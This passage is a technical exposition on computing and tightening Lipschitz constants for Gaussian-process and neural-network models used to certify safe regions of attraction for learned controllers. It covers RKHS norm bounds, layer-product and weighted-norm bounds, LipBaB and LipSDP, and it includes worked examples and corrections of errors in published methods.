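This bound is thirty times larger than necessary. Rice's formula, a classical result on how often a random function crosses a given level, shows that 3.6 s / l is enough for the same domain and failure probability. The excess matters little to Lederer and colleagues because they use L_f only to extend an error bound from a virtual grid, where nothing has to be computed, and refining that grid widens their error band only logarithmically. The Lyapunov check requires a computation at every grid point, so a constant this large makes it impractical.

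They also warn against using the slope of the posterior mean as L_f. The mean is smoother than the functions it averages over, especially far from the data, where it flattens even though the true function may be steep.

The two assumptions about g are not interchangeable. If we write a function as a sum Σ a_i e_i of orthonormal basis functions of the RKHS, its squared norm is Σ a_i². In a random draw, the a_i are independent standard normal numbers, so each a_i² adds 1 on average, and the sum is infinite for a kernel with infinitely many basis functions. A draw from such a kernel therefore almost never lies in the RKHS, and no B_g exists for it. Lederer and colleagues explain that the RKHS of the squared-exponential kernel contains only analytic functions, which are extremely smooth, whereas the draws can come close to any continuous function.

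The two assumptions also give the probability different meanings. Under the norm bound, g is fixed and only the measurement noise is random. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out that an adversary could even choose the function, as long as its norm stays within the bound. Under the sampling assumption, the 1 − δ guarantee is an average over all the systems the prior might generate, so it can fail every time for the one particular robot an engineer usually has.

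### The pendulum notebook

The authors' public notebook *inverted pendulum*, a copy of which is on notebook.community, shows how these constants look in code. It uses the continuous-time condition, in which the rate of change ∇v(x) · (h(x) + g(x)) must be negative. This rate is a product, so its Lipschitz constant depends on how large the factors are as well as on how fast they change:

L = (bound on the size of h + g) × (Lipschitz constant of ∇v) + L_v (L_h + L_g)

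The kernel in the notebook is the product of a Matérn kernel, a less smooth relative of the squared-exponential, and a linear kernel. This lets the model error grow with distance from the equilibrium. The code sets

L_g = 2 √(kernel variance × linear variance) / lengthscale

The kernel variance is 5 and the lengthscale is 0.2. The linear variance at a state x is ‖x‖² in the 2-norm, so L_g is about 22.4 ‖x‖. The program computes L_g separately for each state because its largest value, 15.8 at the corners of the domain, would be too conservative near the centre.

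The full grid has 500 × 500 = 250,000 points. The program recomputes the Gaussian process prediction at all of them after each of 100 measurements, which according to the notebook takes roughly a minute.

The formula for L_g looks like two standard deviations of the slope at a single point, which would be 2s / l for a squared-exponential kernel. For the product kernel, the formula gives less than even two standard deviations. The slope along one coordinate has variance 5 + 375 ‖x‖², so two standard deviations are 4.5 at the equilibrium, where the code gives 0, and 27.7 at the corners, where it gives 15.8. The code also uses the largest entry of the closed-loop matrix as L_h, but a proper norm of a 2 × 2 matrix can be up to twice as large. It also keeps the sign of the known model's acceleration, although the formula requires the absolute value.

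The notebook's stated purpose is to illustrate the algorithm, and it does this well. In the 2016 paper's version of the experiment, the level set computed from the wrong prior model contained unsafe states, while the one certified after 100 measurements lay inside the true region of attraction. But the constant in the code is not a proven bound, so a user who coarsens the grid because the constant seems conservative may be relying on a margin that doesn't exist.

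### The dispute over the norm bound

A proof based on the RKHS is only as good as B_g, and B_g enters it twice. Besides L_g, it determines the width of the confidence band, for which Berkenkamp and colleagues use

β_n = B_g + 4R √(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here R is the noise level and γ_n measures how much n measurements can reveal about g. An underestimate of B_g therefore shrinks the allowances for both model error and the grid. Using the slopes of the learned mean and band in place of L_g would not help, because the band's half-width β_n σ_n can change at a rate of up to β_n s / l, and β_n is larger than B_g.

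Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can supply this number in practice. An engineer may know a machine's mass range or top speed, but no method turns such knowledge into a bound on an RKHS norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats the point and concludes that algorithms of this type cannot currently guarantee safety in practice as long as safety depends on a norm bound.

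The kernel parameters raise a similar problem. If the engineer chooses a squared-exponential kernel with too long a lengthscale, the true g may lie outside the RKHS, and then no finite B_g is correct. According to *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021), choosing suitable kernel parameters requires a probabilistic Lipschitz constant of the unknown function, so deriving L_g from those parameters at best recovers the constant the engineer used to choose them.

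Most implementers avoid the question by fixing β at 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2 with SafeOpt, an algorithm that maximizes an unknown function while trying only inputs whose value it predicts to be above a safety threshold. They generated a function from an RKHS and ran the algorithm 10,000 times with fresh noise and random safe starting points. It tried an unsafe input in 2,862 runs (29%). They had set the Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope on a fine grid, so it did not cause these failures. In a companion experiment, they used functions with norm 10, for which the theory requires β to be above 10. The band's failure rate varied widely between those functions, so the 29% is not a general figure. It does show that β = 2, the value used in both pendulum experiments, can fail often.

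Fiedler and colleagues drop the norm bound and assume a Lipschitz constant L directly. Their algorithm LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization) uses the Gaussian process only to choose where to measure next. Its safety guarantee comes from L. If a measurement y has noise of at most E, the function is at least y − E − Ld at distance d from the measured point. Unlike B_g, a bound on a rate of change has a physical meaning that an engineer can check. But the circularity remains, because someone must still know L in advance. The remedy is also incomplete for Lyapunov certification, because a Lipschitz bound on g replaces B_g in L_g but not in β_n. To eliminate B_g, the whole confidence band would have to come from the Lipschitz constant too.

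Other researchers try to estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does so during exploration and treats the norm as a local quantity, so that a steep region does not limit exploration in a smooth one. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) adds statistical guarantees for the estimate and applies the method to a real inverted pendulum. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) class both methods as probabilistic, meaning that they treat the unknown function as random. They consider this unsuitable for many control problems, in which the function is fixed.

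Finite data alone can give only a lower bound on the true function's RKHS norm. We can compute exactly the smallest norm of any function in the RKHS that passes through the measured points. The true function has at least this norm, and could have a much larger one if it oscillates between the points. As the points become denser, the computed norm rises towards the true value. Wenzel and colleagues prove how fast it converges for kernels of finite smoothness and sufficiently smooth functions. They fit this form of convergence to the norms computed on increasingly dense grids and extrapolate to the limit.

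Wenzel and colleagues' estimates are very accurate on test functions. For sin(2πx) with one Matérn kernel, the true norm is 21.192 and the estimate is 21.190. A second algorithm, designed to give an upper bound, returns 21.288. They write that this algorithm always gave an upper bound where the true norm was known, but their results contain an exception. For the same function with the roughest kernel, it returned 4.49873, which is below the true norm of 4.49880. The difference is negligible in practice, but it supports their caveat that the method remains partly heuristic with finitely many points.

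The method does not resolve the circularity for a robot, because it needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid over the whole domain, and every measurement must be safe to take. Wenzel and colleagues apply it to a chemical reactor's controller, which a computer can evaluate anywhere without risk. They also exclude the squared-exponential kernel, because the necessary theory does not yet exist for it. For the reactor they use the exponential kernel, whose functions need not be Lipschitz, so even knowing the norm exactly would not give an L_g.

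### Dynamics learned by a neural network

A neural network can replace the Gaussian process as the model of the dynamics. This removes the kernel and the RKHS norm, but the proof still needs a Lipschitz constant for the true system. Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, train one network φ to approximate the continuous-time dynamics f and a second to provide a Lyapunov function and a controller. A solver then proves that the Lyapunov function decreases along φ at a rate of at least β, which here is a safety margin, not the width of a confidence band.

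To carry the result over to f, they bound the error of φ between samples. Let every state-input pair lie within δ of a sample, let α be the largest error at any sample, and let K_f and K_φ be the Lipschitz constants of f and φ. Going from a pair to its nearest sample and back gives

‖f − φ‖ ≤ K_f δ + α + K_φ δ

If this bound times the steepest slope of the Lyapunov function is below β, the function also decreases along the true dynamics.

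For an inverted pendulum, Zhou and colleagues report K_f < 33.214, K_φ = 633.806, δ = 0.00005 and α = 0.005. The error bound is then 0.038, and multiplying it by the slope bound of 0.51 gives 0.0196, just below the margin β = 0.02. The learned network contributes 0.032 of the 0.038, while the true system contributes 0.0017. If K_φ had been as small as K_f, the samples could have been ten times as far apart, which in three dimensions means a thousandth as many samples.

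The assumption that K_f is known is easy to meet in a simulation. The value 33.214 is the length of the gradient (19.62, 2.67, 26.67) of the pendulum's equation, and calculating it requires the true mass, length and friction. Still, the example supports Fiedler and colleagues' view that Lipschitz constants are accessible to engineers. The true mass is 0.15 kg, but someone who knew only that it was at least 0.1 kg, along with the length and the friction coefficient, would obtain 44.7, a valid bound that is only a third larger.

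The distance δ is harder to accept. The pendulum's domain is a disc of radius 4 in the state space, and its torque ranges from −20 to 20. Placing a sample within 0.00005 of every point would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ samples, or more than 6 billion if they covered only the torques that the controller chooses. Zhou and colleagues used 9 million for the simpler Van der Pol oscillator. The formula is sound, but the pendulum certificate depends on denser sampling than any realistic data set provides.

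Zhou and colleagues also prove that if f has Lipschitz constant L in the maximum norm, then for every ε > 0 some network with one hidden layer stays within ε of f and has a Lipschitz constant of at most L + ε. They first smooth f by local averaging, which does not increase its Lipschitz constant, and then apply a theorem that networks can approximate a smooth function and its derivatives at the same time.

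The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this network. Zhou and colleagues train φ to minimize the mean squared error at the samples, which hardly constrains the slopes between them. A ripple of height 0.005 can have a slope of 600 if it is narrow enough, and it would barely change the training error. The bound on K_φ was 19 times larger than K_f. They computed it with LipSDP, which returns an upper bound, so some of the excess may come from looseness in the bound and not from the network.

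## Bounds from multiplying layer norms, and cheap ways to tighten them

Unlike the dynamics, the policy is fully known. The engineer can read every weight of the network, so finding its Lipschitz constant L_π takes computation but no assumptions about the physical system. The method that needs the least computation multiplies the norms of the layers, but the resulting bound is often far too large.

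### The layer-product bound

Let A₁, …, A_n be the network's weight matrices (W_k in the earlier formula), and let every activation have Lipschitz constant 1. Feed two states x and x' into the network and compare the outputs y_k and y'_k of layer k. The biases cancel in the difference, the matrix stretches the difference by at most its norm ‖A_k‖, and the activation cannot stretch it further:

‖y_k − y'_k‖ ≤ ‖A_k‖ ‖y_{k−1} − y'_{k−1}‖

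Applying this to each layer in turn gives the layer-product bound

L_π ≤ ‖A_n‖ ⋯ ‖A₂‖ ‖A₁‖

‖A‖ is the largest singular value in the 2-norm and the largest column sum of absolute values in the 1-norm. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the 2-norm version arguably the most popular bound for large networks, because a simple iterative method quickly computes each layer's largest singular value.

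A small network from Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, shows how much the product can lose. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output, with A₁ = [[4, −1], [−1, 1]], A₂ = [1, 2] and no biases:

π(x) = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 2 ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The columns of A₁ have absolute sums 5 and 2, and those of A₂ have 1 and 2, so the product of the largest sums is 5 × 2 = 10.

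We can find the exact constant by listing the possible combinations of active units (those with positive input). The network is linear for each combination, and the 1-norm constant of a linear function with one output is the largest absolute entry of its gradient.

| Active units | Gradient | 1-norm constant | Example state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | (−1, −2) |
| First only | (4, −1) | 4 | (1, 0) |
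| Second only | (−2, 2) | 2 | (−1, 0) |
| Both | (2, 1) | 2 | (1, 2) |

All four patterns occur, so the exact constant is 4.

Part of the excess comes from misalignment between the layers. Increasing x₁ by 1 changes the hidden units' inputs by 4 and −1, a total of 5 in absolute value. The output weight of 2 applies only to the second unit, which receives 1 of those 5, but the product of norms applies it to all 5. Using each unit's own output weight gives 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6.

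The reduction from 6 to 4 depends on the activation. The two routes from x₁ to the output contribute 4 and −2, so with ReLU the slope is greatest when the second unit is off. The product is larger because it has to hold for every activation with Lipschitz constant 1. If we replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the second contribution could change sign, and the slope would reach 6.

The product is therefore exact only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up, on output, with the direction the next layer stretches most, and the activations pass the change on in full. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which the activations pass on nothing. Let y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). The product of the layer norms is one million, but the true constant is 0 because y is never negative and z is therefore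 always zero.

Biases can have a similar effect. Suppose that 50 hidden units with output weight 1 and 50 with output weight −1 each compute ReLU(x − b). If b is the same for every unit, the output is always zero. If the positive units share one value of b and the negative units share a larger one, the slope between those two values is 50. The product of the layer norms is 100 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the biases. Kuang and colleagues prove that such gaps can grow in proportion to the number of units in the layer, for tanh as well as ReLU.

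### How the gap grows with depth

Because the bound is a product, errors at successive layers multiply. Suppose a wide ReLU layer sits between two matrices, and the directions that the two matrices stretch most are random and unrelated. Whichever units are active, they pass on at most about 1/π ≈ 0.32 of a change from one direction to the other. If a single direction dominates each matrix, the product is too large by a factor of about π per hidden layer, or about 90,000 for ten hidden layers.

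Measurements on small networks are consistent with this. In *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Pintore and Després (2024) generated 1,000 random networks with two hidden layers of 10 and 6 units, small enough to try every combination of active and inactive units. The largest slope over all combinations averaged 14% of the product of the layer norms and ranged from 6% to 28%. The product was about seven times too large on average, and possibly more, since some combinations may not occur for any input.

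Some ReLU networks approximate x² on the interval from 0 to 1, and the approximation improves as layers are added. The slope of these networks stays below 2 at any depth. In one construction, however, each additional layer multiplies the product of the layer norms by 4 in the maximum norm, so with ten hidden layers the product is about 500,000. The product is much larger than the slope because the layers contain large weights that cancel, while the norms depend only on the size of the weights.

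According to Kuang and colleagues, earlier experiments found gaps ranging from a factor of 100 to more than 10²⁰. The gap depends on the network's width, depth and training, so an engineer can't correct the product by dividing it by a standard factor. Even a gap of 100 would make the grid check impractical, since the loose policy bound in the earlier example was only 20 times too large.

### The exact constant

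For a ReLU network, the exact constant is the largest matrix norm over all activation patterns that occur. A network with N hidden units has up to 2^N patterns, and the hard part is deciding which ones occur. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact 2-norm constant is NP-hard even for one hidden layer. No known algorithm can do this for every network in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

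*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the result to the other p-norms, including the 1-norm, and examines whether having few inputs makes the problem easy. Fewer inputs help, but under a standard complexity assumption the exponent in the running time must still grow with the number of inputs. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) finds that the problem remains hard in the 2-norm for networks whose output weights are all positive, like the one above, a case that earlier work had left open.

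Even approximating the Lipschitz constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers. An algorithm that did so would have to return zero whenever the true constant is zero, and recognizing those networks is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time upper bound that is always valid is therefore arbitrarily loose on some networks.

These results concern the worst case as networks grow, so a policy for a small robot can still be manageable. The pendulum policy of Berkenkamp and colleagues has two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, which gives 2⁶⁴ conceivable activation patterns. But the units in the first layer switch on or off along 32 lines in the input plane, which divide it into at most 529 regions, and the second layer can divide each of these into at most 529 smaller ones. At most 280,000 patterns can therefore occur, few enough for a computer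 to check quickly. For three hidden layers of 128 units, the same count gives an upper limit of about 5.6 × 10¹¹.

Exact solvers try to avoid visiting every region. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, names two earlier ones, both limited to ReLU. LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis (2020), formulates the problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers, and handles the 1-norm and the maximum norm. LipBaB, by Bhowmick and colleagues (2021), uses branch and bound and works with any p-norm. It proceeds as follows:

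1. Find the units that might switch on or off within the given set of inputs, and treat their slopes as unknown numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Use these intervals to compute an upper bound on the norm of the gradient.
3. Take the region with the largest upper bound and split it into a part where one undecided unit is active and a part where it is inactive.
4. When a region has no undecided units left, compute its norm exactly. This gives a lower bound for the whole network.
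5. Discard every region whose upper bound is below the best lower bound, and return to step 3 until the two bounds meet.

For the network above, with unknown slopes d₁ and d₂, the first entry of the gradient is 4d₁ − 2d₂, which lies between −2 and 4. The second entry is −d₁ + 2d₂, which lies between −1 and 2. The upper bound is therefore 4 before any splitting, and the gradient at the state (1, 0) attains this bound.

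If the user stops the program early, the current upper bound is still valid. Splittgerber extends the method to any continuous piecewise linear network, including those with max-pooling or sorting activations, and starts it with a lower bound from the gradients at a few random points. The extended method still does not handle smooth activations, so it could not compute the Lipschitz constant of the tanh Lyapunov network that Richards and colleagues trained.

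### Weighted norms

An engineer who retrains a policy many times needs a bound that takes a fraction of a second to compute. Badings and colleagues tighten the product of layer norms in two ways that keep it fast to compute. They use the resulting Lipschitz constants in a grid check, much like that of Berkenkamp and colleagues, to verify that a system with random disturbances reaches a target and avoids unsafe states.

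Their first refinement corrects the misalignment between layers. It replaces the 1-norm at each layer by a weighted 1-norm,

‖y‖_w = w₁|y₁| + w₂|y₂| + …

where a small weight marks a unit that has little influence on the output. The algorithm computes the weights backwards from the output. It starts with weight 1 for every output and then, for each matrix A_ℓ from the last to the first:

1. For each column j, add up the absolute entries, multiplying the entry in row i by the weight of unit i in the layer above. Call the result s_j.
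2. Let K_ℓ be the largest s_j.
3. Give unit j in the layer below the weight s_j / K_ℓ.

The bound is the product of all the K_ℓ. For A₂ = [1, 2], the sums are 1 and 2, so K₂ = 2 and the hidden units get weights ½ and 1. For A₁, the sums are ½ × 4 + 1 × 1 = 3 and ½ × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.5, so K₁ = 3 and the bound is 3 × 2 = 6.

Badings and colleagues prove that no other choice of hidden-layer weights gives a smaller product. The algorithm also has a simple closed form. If |A| denotes the matrix A with every entry replaced by its absolute value, then unrolling the steps gives

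K_n ⋯ K₁ = ‖ |A_n| ⋯ |A₁| ‖₁

which is a bound that Pintore and Després derive directly. In the example, |A₂||A₁| = [6, 3], and the largest entry is 6. The other entry is also useful, because it shows that the output changes by at most 3 per unit of x₂, so a grid could be coarser in that direction.

Weighting a unit is equivalent to rescaling it. Because ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x) for any positive c, we can halve the first hidden unit's incoming weights and double its outgoing weight without changing the policy. The matrices become [[2, −0.5], [−1, 1]] and [2, 2], and the ordinary product of their norms is 3 × 2 = 6. If we instead divide the incoming weights by 1,000 and multiply the outgoing weight by 1,000, the policy is still unchanged, but the product rises to 1,004. The ordinary product therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

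Kuang and colleagues apply the same idea in the 2-norm, where they have to find the best scaling by numerical search. For a three-layer network of width 100 trained to recognize handwritten digits, the search lowered the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A semidefinite program gave a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds, so rescaling alone achieved a little over half of that reduction.

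The choice between the two norms matters more for wide networks. A 128 × 128 matrix of independent random weights with mean zero and variance 1/128 has a largest singular value of about 2, but its columns have absolute sums of about 9. Weighting hardly helps because all units are about equally influential. For a policy with one output, any 2-norm constant is also valid in the 1-norm, so an engineer can compute both bounds and keep the smaller one. In the earlier example, the two bounds are close. The 2-norm product is 9.6, and the exact 2-norm constant is √17 ≈ 4.1, the length of the gradient (4, −1).

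### Averaged activation operators

The weighted bound of 6 is the best possible for the example if all we know about the activation is that its Lipschitz constant is 1, because the absolute value attains it. A smaller bound has to use the fact that the slope of ReLU is never negative. The second refinement does this by writing

ReLU(x) = ½x + ½|x|

Combettes and Pesquet introduced this approach for the 2-norm, and Badings and colleagues extended it to weighted norms. It works for any activation with slopes between 0 and 1, including tanh, because such an activation is half the identity plus half of a function with Lipschitz constant 1. Badings and colleagues call such activations averaged activation operators.

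With one hidden layer and no biases, the network splits into

A₂ ReLU(A₁x) = ½ A₂A₁x + ½ A₂|A₁x|

The left part is linear, so we can multiply the matrices before taking the norm, and opposing weights cancel. The right part still needs the product of the norms. Hence

L_π ≤ ½ (‖A₂A₁‖ + ‖A₂‖ ‖A₁‖)

In the example, A₂A₁ = [2, 1], so the bound is ½(2 + 10) = 6. This equals the weighted bound only by coincidence, because the two methods remove different parts of the excess. Using the weighted norms in the same formula gives ½(2 + 6) = 4, which is the exact constant.

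The combination works so well here because it gives the slope that remains when the opposing unit is off. The two routes from x₁ to the output contribute 4 and −2. The absolute value of their sum is 2, the sum of their absolute values is 6, and the mean of these is that slope, 4. In larger networks the combined bound is usually not exact, because it adds worst cases that may occur for different inputs or require activation patterns that no input produces.

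For a deeper network, the formula splits every hidden layer in this way. With three matrices it becomes

L_π ≤ ¼ (‖A₃A₂A₁‖ + ‖A₃A₂‖ ‖A₁‖ + ‖A₃‖ ‖A₂A₁‖ + ‖A₃‖ ‖A₂‖ ‖A₁‖)

With n matrices it has 2^(n−1) terms. This is only 8 for a policy with three hidden layers but more than 500 million for 30 matrices. A program doesn't have to add them one at a time, however. Set S₀ = 1 and compute

S_k = Σ_{j<k} ‖A_k ⋯ A_{j+1}‖ S_j

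for k from 1 to n. The bound is S_n / 2^(n−1), and 30 matrices require only 465 norms.

One of the averaged terms is the full product of the layer norms, so without weights the bound is at least that product divided by 2^(n−1). Averaging therefore tightens the bound by at most a factor of two per hidden layer. In the networks that approximate x², the product grows fourfold per layer, so the averaged bound still grows exponentially.

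Pintore and Després also combine averaging with absolute values. In the 1-norm, their bound is never larger than the combined bound of Badings and colleagues, because they multiply the absolute matrices within each term before taking a norm. On average over the 1,000 random networks, averaging alone reduced the product to 45% of its value, absolute values alone to 55%, and the combination to 29%. The enumeration gave 14%, so the combined bound, the tightest of the three, was still about twice as large as necessary. For one of the two constructions of the x² networks, the combined bound was exact at the depths they tabulated.

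### Comparison with LipBaB

Badings and colleagues compared their combined bound with LipBaB on policies and certificate functions from four control problems with two state variables. The networks had three hidden layers of 128 units. Their method took 0.2 seconds on the first call, mostly to compile the code, and 0.0002 seconds on later calls. LipBaB's first bound took 0.5 seconds and was about 40% larger on average. LipBaB usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better one.

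With ten minutes per network, LipBaB usually gave tighter bounds than the fast method. Its bounds for the policies were 31% to 50% smaller, and for one group of policies it found the exact constant, 0.88 on average, compared with 1.67 from the fast method. For the certificate functions, LipBaB's bounds were sometimes larger. On one of these problems they averaged 57, compared with 39 for the fast method.

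The fast bound may look better here than it would on ordinary networks, because the policies' initial training penalized layer products above 10. Its speed advantage is more certain. The verification procedure alternates between training the networks and checking them, typically for 3 to 10 rounds of about 20 seconds each, and needs new constants every round. Waiting 100 seconds for a slightly smaller constant would take more time than it saved.

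Ten minutes may be worthwhile for a policy that will not change again. In one of the problems, LipBaB reduced L_π from 2.56 to 1.28. This lowers the factor L_π + 1 in the grid check from 3.56 to 2.28, which allows a grid up to 1.6 times coarser in each direction.

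## Bounds from semidefinite programming

The bounds in the previous section combine the norms of fixed matrices, and they lose accuracy when the worst cases they combine cannot happen together. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) replaces the fixed combination with an optimization called LipSDP. Like the averaging method, LipSDP uses the fact that an activation's slope lies between 0 and 1. It also gives every hidden unit its own weight in the proof, and a solver searches for the weights that give the smallest provable bound on the Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm.

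The optimization is a semidefinite program (SDP), meaning its constraints require certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues. SDPs are convex, so any local optimum is also a global optimum.

### From slopes to a matrix condition

Take a policy with one hidden layer, π(x) = A₂φ(A₁x + b), and feed it two states that differ by a vector δ. The inputs of the hidden units then differ by d = A₁δ. Call the differences between the units' outputs e. Because the slope of the activation lies between 0 and 1, each e_i is some fraction s of d_i, with s between 0 and 1. Hence

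e_i (d_i − e_i) = s(1 − s) d_i² ≥ 0

This inequality contains everything LipSDP knows about a unit. Multiply it by a number t_i ≥ 0, called a multiplier, and add up the results for all units. The sum is still at least zero. To prove that the policy has Lipschitz constant √ρ, it is therefore enough to show that

‖A₂e‖² + 2 Σ t_i e_i (d_i − e_i) ≤ ρ ‖δ‖²

for all vectors δ and e. Dropping the sum, which is never negative for differences that the network really produces, leaves ‖A₂e‖² ≤ ρ‖δ‖², and A₂e is the difference between the two control inputs.

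Everything in this inequality is quadratic in δ and e, so we can write it as a condition on one matrix. Let T be the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. The inequality holds for all δ and e exactly when

M(ρ, T) = [[−ρI, A₁ᵀT], [TA₁, A₂ᵀA₂ − 2T]]

has no positive eigenvalue. The entries of M are linear in ρ and T, so minimizing ρ under this condition is an SDP. If the slopes lie between other limits α and β, such as 0 and 1/4 for the sigmoid, only the coefficients change.

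A standard step, the Schur complement, makes the condition smaller. For a given e, the worst δ is A₁ᵀTe/ρ. Substituting it eliminates δ and leaves a matrix with one row per hidden unit, which must have no negative eigenvalue:

ρ(2T − A₂ᵀA₂) − T A₁A₁ᵀ T ⪰ 0

Applying the same step in the other direction gives an equivalent 3 × 3 block matrix. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) uses this form because it is linear in the network's weights when T is fixed.

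For deeper networks, LipSDP sums one inequality for each hidden unit. For the pendulum policy of Berkenkamp and colleagues, which has two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, this requires 64 multipliers and a 66 × 66 matrix. LipSDP also works for smooth activations, so unlike the exact solvers, it could bound the Lipschitz constant of the tanh network of Richards and colleagues.

### An example to check by hand

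The small network from the previous section has A₁ = [[4, −1], [−1, 1]] and A₂ = [1, 2]. Its exact 2-norm constant is √17 ≈ 4.12, and the product of its spectral norms is 9.62. The two matrices we need are

A₁A₁ᵀ = [[17, −5], [−5, 2]] and A₂ᵀA₂ = [[1, 2], [2, 4]]

Choose the multipliers T = diag(1, 8). The smaller condition becomes

[[ρ − 17, 40 − 2ρ], [40 − 2ρ, 12ρ − 128]] ⪰ 0

For ρ = 17.4 this is [[0.4, 5.2], [5.2, 80.8]]. Multiplying it from both sides by a vector (a, b) gives

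0.4a² + 10.4ab + 80.8b² = 0.4(a + 13b)² + 13.2b²

which is never negative. This proves that √17.4 ≈ 4.17 is a Lipschitz constant of the policy, and anyone can confirm the proof without running a solver. The smallest ρ that these multipliers allow is the larger root of 2ρ² − 43ρ + 144 = 0, or 17.35, which also gives 4.17 after rounding.

The multipliers diag(1, 8) are slightly suboptimal. With T = diag(1, 6.8) and ρ = 17, the matrix is [[0, 0], [0, 70.72]], so LipSDP proves the exact constant √17.

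In the earlier grid example with L_v = 2 and L_f = 1.5, lowering the policy bound from 9.62 to 4.12 reduces L_Δv from 33.9 to 17.4. The grid can then be almost twice as coarse in each direction, which reduces the number of points by a factor of about 4 in two dimensions and 14 in four dimensions.

### Using a 2-norm bound in the 1-norm theorem

The grid theorem uses the 1-norm, so the engineer has to convert a LipSDP bound L₂. As mentioned earlier, this costs at most a factor of √p for a policy with p outputs, because a vector's 2-norm is never larger than its 1-norm, and the 1-norm of a vector with p entries is at most √p times its 2-norm:

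‖π(x) − π(x')‖₁ ≤ √p ‖π(x) − π(x')‖₂ ≤ √p L₂ ‖x − x'‖₂ ≤ √p L₂ ‖x − x'‖₁

p is 1 for any Lyapunov function and for a policy that outputs a single motor torque, so the bound carries over unchanged. In the example, the bound is 4.12, slightly above the exact value of 4 that the combined bound of Badings and colleagues gives.

Fazlyab and colleagues' formula for converting Lipschitz constants between norms omits a factor of √p, where p is the number of outputs, when the inputs and outputs both use the 1-norm. For example, the map (x₁, x₂) ↦ (x₁, x₁) has a 2-norm constant of √2, and the formula gives √2 for the 1-norm too. The correct 1-norm constant is 2, because moving x₁ by 1 changes the output by 2 in that norm. Their derivation is valid only if the output norm has order at most 2 and the input norm has order at least 2. For a policy with several outputs, a program that used the formula could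 make the required margin too small.

With two outputs, running LipSDP twice often gives a smaller bound than √2 L₂ and never a larger one. The sum |y₁| + |y₂| equals the larger of |y₁ + y₂| and |y₁ − y₂|, so we can run LipSDP once with the two rows of the last weight matrix added and once with them subtracted, then keep the larger bound.

If all the available constants are in the 2-norm, restating the grid theorem in that norm is better. The corner of a grid cell with side h in n dimensions is nh/2 from the centre in the 1-norm but only √n h/2 in the 2-norm. In four dimensions, using 2-norm constants with 2-norm distances at least halves the required margin.

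### Multipliers for layers, units and pairs of units

Fazlyab and colleagues propose three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier for all units in a layer, LipSDP-Neuron uses one for each unit, and LipSDP-Network adds one for each pair of units. More multipliers make the SDP slower to solve and were supposed to tighten the bound.

In the example, one multiplier for the whole layer gives a bound of 5.68, compared with 4.12 for separate multipliers. A single multiplier can't account for the second unit's small input weights and large output weight. For the same reason, as Kuang and colleagues note, rescaling the units of a ReLU network changes the LipSDP-Layer bound but not the policy or the LipSDP-Neuron bound.

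LipSDP-Network is wrong. It relies on a lemma that extends the slope inequality to pairs of units, on the grounds that they share the same activation function:

(e_i − e_j)((d_i − d_j) − (e_i − e_j)) ≥ 0

Pauli and colleagues give a counterexample with two ReLU units. One unit's input rises from −1.5 to 0, so d₁ = 1.5 and e₁ = 0. The other's rises from 0 to 1, so d₂ = e₂ = 1. The left side is then (−1)(0.5 + 1) = −1.5. (The paper's notation doubles this number, so the −2 it prints should be −3, but only the sign matters.) The proof of the lemma fails because it treats the two units as if they started from the same point on the activation curve, while in the counterexample one starts where ReLU is flat and the other where it begins to rise.

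The error can make the bound meaningless. Pauli and colleagues consider the network

tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5

which closely follows the cosine between −π/2 and π/2 and has a steepest slope of about 0.93. If we use only the multiplier for the pair, the terms with A₁ cancel, and the matrix condition holds for every positive ρ, however small. LipSDP-Network would therefore certify that this function is practically constant. With one multiplier per unit, the condition gives a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is valid and nearly tight.

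Pauli and colleagues correct the error by restricting T to diagonal matrices, which leaves LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer unchanged. Fazlyab and colleagues use these two versions in their main comparisons, so the bounds in those comparisons remain valid. Anyone who takes an L_π from older code, or from a paper that specifies only "LipSDP", still needs to check which version produced it.

### How tight the bounds are

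Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller bounds than Combettes and Pesquet's averaging method on networks with five hidden layers that classify handwritten digits. The LipSDP-Neuron bounds were also close to the norm of the product of the weight matrices, ‖A_n ⋯ A₁‖. Fazlyab and colleagues treat this norm as a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, so they conclude that their bounds are almost equal to the true constants.

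This norm is not always a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network, because the units may never all be active at once. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which has slope 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2. LipSDP also gives 2, twice the true constant. The comparison with averaging is therefore sound, but the evidence that LipSDP is nearly exact is weaker than it looks.

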